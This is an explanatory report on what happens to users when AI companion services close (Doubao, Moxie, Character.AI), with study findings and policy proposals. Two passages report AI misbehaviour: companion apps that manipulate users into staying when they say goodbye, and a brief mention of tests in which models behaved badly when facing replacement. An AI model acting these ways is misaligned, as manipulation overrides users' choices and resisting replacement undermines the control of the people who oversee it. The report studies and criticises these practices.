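| Suggested successor | Maoxiang, ByteDance's app for AI characters | None reported |

Qwen had the better export tool, but anyone who missed the deadline lost their chats. Doubao gave people three more months to save theirs, with much clumsier tools.

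Reports disagree on whether users could move Doubao's characters to Maoxiang. Sixth Tone describes the three months as a period for migrating them, while The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* reports that neither company let users take a character with them. Interviews in 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) help explain the difference. The article doesn't name the app, but its description fits Doubao. Users could select chat records by hand and import them into a separate app. They could therefore transfer some text but not, according to 经济观察报, the character's memory of past conversations.

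Users couldn't transfer any of their chats with a public character that someone else had made. Xiaojing, a graduate student, had talked to one for 673 days. She wrote out its personality from memory and rebuilt it elsewhere, but the new version's replies were incoherent. A provider has some reason to protect another user's character design, but this one could have given Xiaojing the conversations without the creator's private settings.

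### How users responded

Zhan Wei, another user interviewed by 冷杉RECORD, learned of the closure three days after it happened, when she opened the app to talk about a relative who had just died. A notice period of less than two weeks can easily fall within an illness, a funeral or a holiday.

Rebuilding a companion had mixed results. One user, Yezi, paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and loaded these into another role-playing app. Her companion could no longer tell the time and no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but she was happy to have it back. Li, a student interviewed by Sixth Tone, created several copies of her character and found that each fell short. A third user gave up on Maoxiang because it showed ads and its characters easily slipped out of role.

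Users filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer platforms and gave the replacement app bad reviews. Some refused to move their data, and unconfirmed "inside information" spread that the closure was temporary. By mid-August the companies hadn't responded publicly. A Doubao user who believed the rumor could have lost their chats permanently on October 15. A plain statement that the characters would not return would have given people a reason to save their chats.

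Many campaigners insisted they were defending their "digital intellectual property" and weren't attached to their agents. Several interviewees had faced contempt when people around them learned of the relationship. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress.

### What makes an ending worse

The MIT Media Lab study *“Death” of a Chatbot* examined how people interpret the end of an AI companion. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities in January 2026, and 307,717 of them still had readable text. A language model flagged 86,551 of these as about an ending. The researchers read about 800 of the flagged posts closely, stopping when new posts no longer changed their categories.

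The researchers' figure of over 80,000 posts discussing endings is probably too high. When they read 500 random posts themselves, they found 50 about an ending, which suggests a total of about 31,000. The model flagged 68 of the same 500 posts, 27 of them wrongly. The probable overcount matters less for the main findings, which come from the posts the researchers read.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company and model that ran it. One wrote of a companion that had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid," another app. Users who thought this way could believe that an update had trapped their companion without changing who it was. The study describes seven common patterns:

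| How the user understands the ending | Can it be reversed? | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has trapped or altered the companion | Yes | Intense |
| A new model has permanently killed the companion | No | Intense |
| The software has a fault | Yes | Moderate |
| The platform has made the companion break up with the user | Yes | Intense |
| The companion has chosen to leave | Unclear | Moderate to intense |
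| The user has left a companion they loved | Unclear | Intense |
| The user has left a companion that mattered little | Unclear | Mild |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck trying to fix it. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new system, watched the companion fail again, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who chose to leave showed the most closure, even when leaving hurt.

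This doesn't prove that giving users the decision would help them recover, because people who choose to leave may already be more ready for it. Each post captures a single moment, so the researchers couldn't follow anyone's recovery. Their summary table also lists repeated attempts at fixing as a common response in all seven patterns, including the endings users chose, so the contrast may be weaker than the text implies.

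The study draws on the idea of ambiguous loss, a loss that a person can neither confirm nor rule out. Doubao's archive could have had this effect, since the character's words were still on the screen but it no longer answered. ByteDance could have reduced the ambiguity by stating on the archive page that the character had ended permanently and when the chats would disappear. Deleting the chats sooner would have been a worse solution, because people needed time to save them.

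### Designing a goodbye

Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew four principles from their findings and illustrated them with mock-ups of an app whose companion is a small cloud, chosen because clouds form and disappear.

- *Closure.* When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to end the relationship. The companion describes it as having a beginning, a middle and an end.
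- *Restoration.* After the ending, the app reviews what the user learned and how they have used it with other people.
- *Practice.* Role-play has a clear label and a visible exit button, and the app presents it as rehearsal for a real conversation.
- *Relatedness.* The app suggests contacting a friend and helps the user write the message.

The researchers hadn't tested any of these designs with users, and the designs suit a planned ending better than a forced one. If a company has run out of money, a message congratulating users on their growth would be misleading, and probably insulting. The researchers also recognize that some people have no safe alternative. One user in their data had worked out that she was transgender while talking to a companion. Urging someone like her to confide in family could be dangerous.

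Their practical recommendations would be useful in more situations. They want companies to assess how an update will affect attached users before releasing it, run the old and new models side by side for a while, let the companion acknowledge a coming change, and offer exports in open formats.

Many companion apps are currently designed to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues collected 1,200 replies to farewells from six popular apps. Roughly four in ten replies were manipulative. Some companions told users they were leaving too soon, hinted at a secret or a photo they would miss, or described holding them back. One of the six, the wellbeing app Flourish, did none of this.

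The researchers then tried these tactics on US adults in controlled chats. With the most effective tactic, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as they did with a neutral reply. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Some of the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. The study covered only the end of a conversation, not what these apps do when a user deletes an account or the company closes. But a companion that makes it hard to end a chat is a poor choice to deliver its own retirement notice. Article 19 of the Chinese rules prohibits this kind of obstruction, and companies elsewhere could switch it off.

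### Who should be responsible?

Yang and colleagues recruited 72 US adults online and asked them about the shutdown of Moxie, a children's robot. In August 2025 the researchers compiled a four-minute video from clips of distressed children and showed it to the participants. The participants then chose from a list who was responsible, explained why, and said what each party should have done.

They named the robot company most often, but most of them also saw duties for others:

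| Party | What participants wanted from it |
|---|---|
| Company | Sound finances, a plan for closure, and warnings that children may become attached |
| Developers | Basic functions that work offline, or a final update that restores them |
| Marketers | No advertising of the robot as a companion |
| Parents | Limits on use, time with other children, and an explanation that the robot isn't alive |
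| Government | Regulation, cheap loans to struggling companies, or even buying one to keep it running |

Democrats tended to blame the company and wanted public action, while Republicans emphasized parents more and favored market solutions, such as a $10 monthly fee. Parents wrote about the practical work of guiding a child, and people without children were more likely to ask why anyone had bought the robot. The sample included only 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans, so a larger study should test these differences.

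Respondents were about evenly split between yes and no on whether the service should have to continue when a child has formed a strong bond, and a substantial share were unsure. Some opponents asked who would pay if the company was bankrupt, or thought the attachment was unhealthy. Others argued that everyone has to face losses and that a child should learn to cope with them.

The participants hadn't owned a Moxie, and the video showed only upset children. They might have viewed the company more favorably if they had also seen children who lost interest. Still, the split is useful because it separates two duties that are easy to confuse. A person can think Embodied had no duty to run its servers forever and still expect it to have planned for the day they closed.

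The company should prepare the robot for retirement, because neither parents nor a government can write the final software update, though parents can explain the closure. By the time a company fails, it may have neither the staff nor the money to do this work. The only solution is a duty that applies while the company is healthy, which a regulator or a large buyer would have to impose.

### What companies promise

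Large AI companies tend to give developers clearer promises than they give ordinary users. Anthropic commits to giving developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o for the final time, although some of them had objected strongly to the first removal. Pulse subscribers also got two weeks' notice.

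In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the parameters) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the possibility that models have morally relevant interests, and tests in which models behaved badly when facing replacement.

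Stored weights alone don't give a user their agent back. To restore it, someone would need to:

1. load the weights onto suitable hardware and pay to run them;
2. recreate the software around the model, including its instructions, tools and safety filters;
3. reconnect the user's memories, which the provider may have deleted by then;
4. give that user access.

Anthropic has promised only to preserve its models' weights. Those weights are the same for every user, so they don't contain the record of one person's relationship with the model. The promise is also weakest in a bankruptcy, when the company may cease to exist.

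Continued access is more useful to someone attached to a model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and did not promise to do the same for other models. Running every old model indefinitely would take hardware away from newer ones, and an old model may have safety flaws that its successor fixes.

### Testing the main proposals

The table compares six proposals. The last column covers the Chinese rules, the GDPR, the EU's consumer law on digital content and California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. Other countries may have relevant laws.

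| Proposal | Main cost or risk | Already required? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | A failing company may be unable to keep running | China requires notice but sets no minimum; the EU requires reasonable notice of harmful changes to a digital service |
| Gradual reduction | Users may feel that the companion is rejecting them | No |
| Final export | A readable file of secrets, and material for endless rebuilding | China requires a way to copy chats; the GDPR gives people a right to their data |
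| Open-source release | Leaked data, unsafe models and no support | No |
| Funds held in reserve | Higher costs for small companies | No |
| Human support | Staff costs, and sensitive data about who needs help | China and California require responses to suicide risk while a service runs, with no specific duty after it closes |

Sixty days' notice would be a reasonable minimum for a solvent company. Under the GDPR, a company can take a month to answer a request for data, so a service that gave two weeks' notice could close before the reply arrived. Users also need time to try a successor, and those whose agents run errands need time to transfer unfinished tasks.

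A notice period is expensive if the service has to keep generating replies. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). At that rate, two more months would cost $16 million to $18 million, nearly as much as Disney's $20 million offer. Those losses include legal and other costs, so a minimal service would be cheaper. A law could require a shorter period of conversation followed by a longer period in which users can read and download their chats. Storing text costs far less than running a model, but it keeps private data on the servers longer.

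A provider could withdraw a companion gradually by first turning off its unprompted messages, then limiting daily use, and finally ending conversations on a fixed date. This might give people time to rebuild other routines, but nobody appears to have tested it on users attached to their companions. Replika's users were hurt when their companions turned cold, and a companion that becomes less available without explanation could have a similar effect. The app itself should therefore announce the schedule, and the provider should leave the companion's personality unchanged.

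**A final export** is the cheapest proposal for a company to prepare in advance, and the Chinese closures show how much the details matter. A good export would include all chats in one file, the character's description and the memories the system had derived. It would work even for someone who had never planned to leave.

The hardest objection to exports is that they may prolong dependence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend them because records help people make sense of a loss, but the user caught in a "cyclical sequence of pain" was working from saved conversations. Withholding the file would be paternalistic and would hurt people who need it as evidence or for practical reasons. A company could instead offer two versions, a readable keepsake and a technical file for a new service, and explain that a rebuilt companion may behave differently.

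**Open-source release.** Several people in the Moxie survey wanted families to be able to run the robot's software themselves. OpenMoxie shows that this can work but that few families have the skills. A company may not own all the code it uses, and a model trained on private conversations could reveal some of them to anyone who downloads it. After release, nobody can force users to install a safety fix. Publishing only the instructions for connecting a robot to a new server avoids most of these risks and is often enough for others to build a replacement.

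Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require insurance, money held by a third party or a written transition plan before a companion robot goes on sale. The money would have to be held outside the company, or creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy. EU law already has a similar rule for package holidays, requiring sellers to have protection that refunds customers and brings travelers home if the seller fails.

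For a robot, the reserve could cover a final update, a few months of downloads and some technical support. It doesn't need to pay for years of service. Even this limited reserve would burden a startup, and a large deposit could leave the market to companies like ByteDance. Basing the amount on the number of active users would reduce this problem. A company with a few hundred customers could post a small bond, while one with millions would have to show that it could pay for an orderly closure.

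Some parents in the Moxie survey suggested a managed phase-out and access to a counselor. This support would help people whose distress a data export can't relieve, without requiring them to become attached to another product. Counseling for everyone would be expensive and mostly unnecessary, since many users feel only mild disappointment.

The retirement notice should list a staffed support contact and local crisis services so that users can ask for help themselves. The contact should stay open for several weeks after the last conversation, and the company should pay another organization in advance to run it, because its own employees may lose their jobs on the day it closes. This is safer than scanning chats to find the users most at risk, which would save money but expose their most private conversations just as the company was closing.
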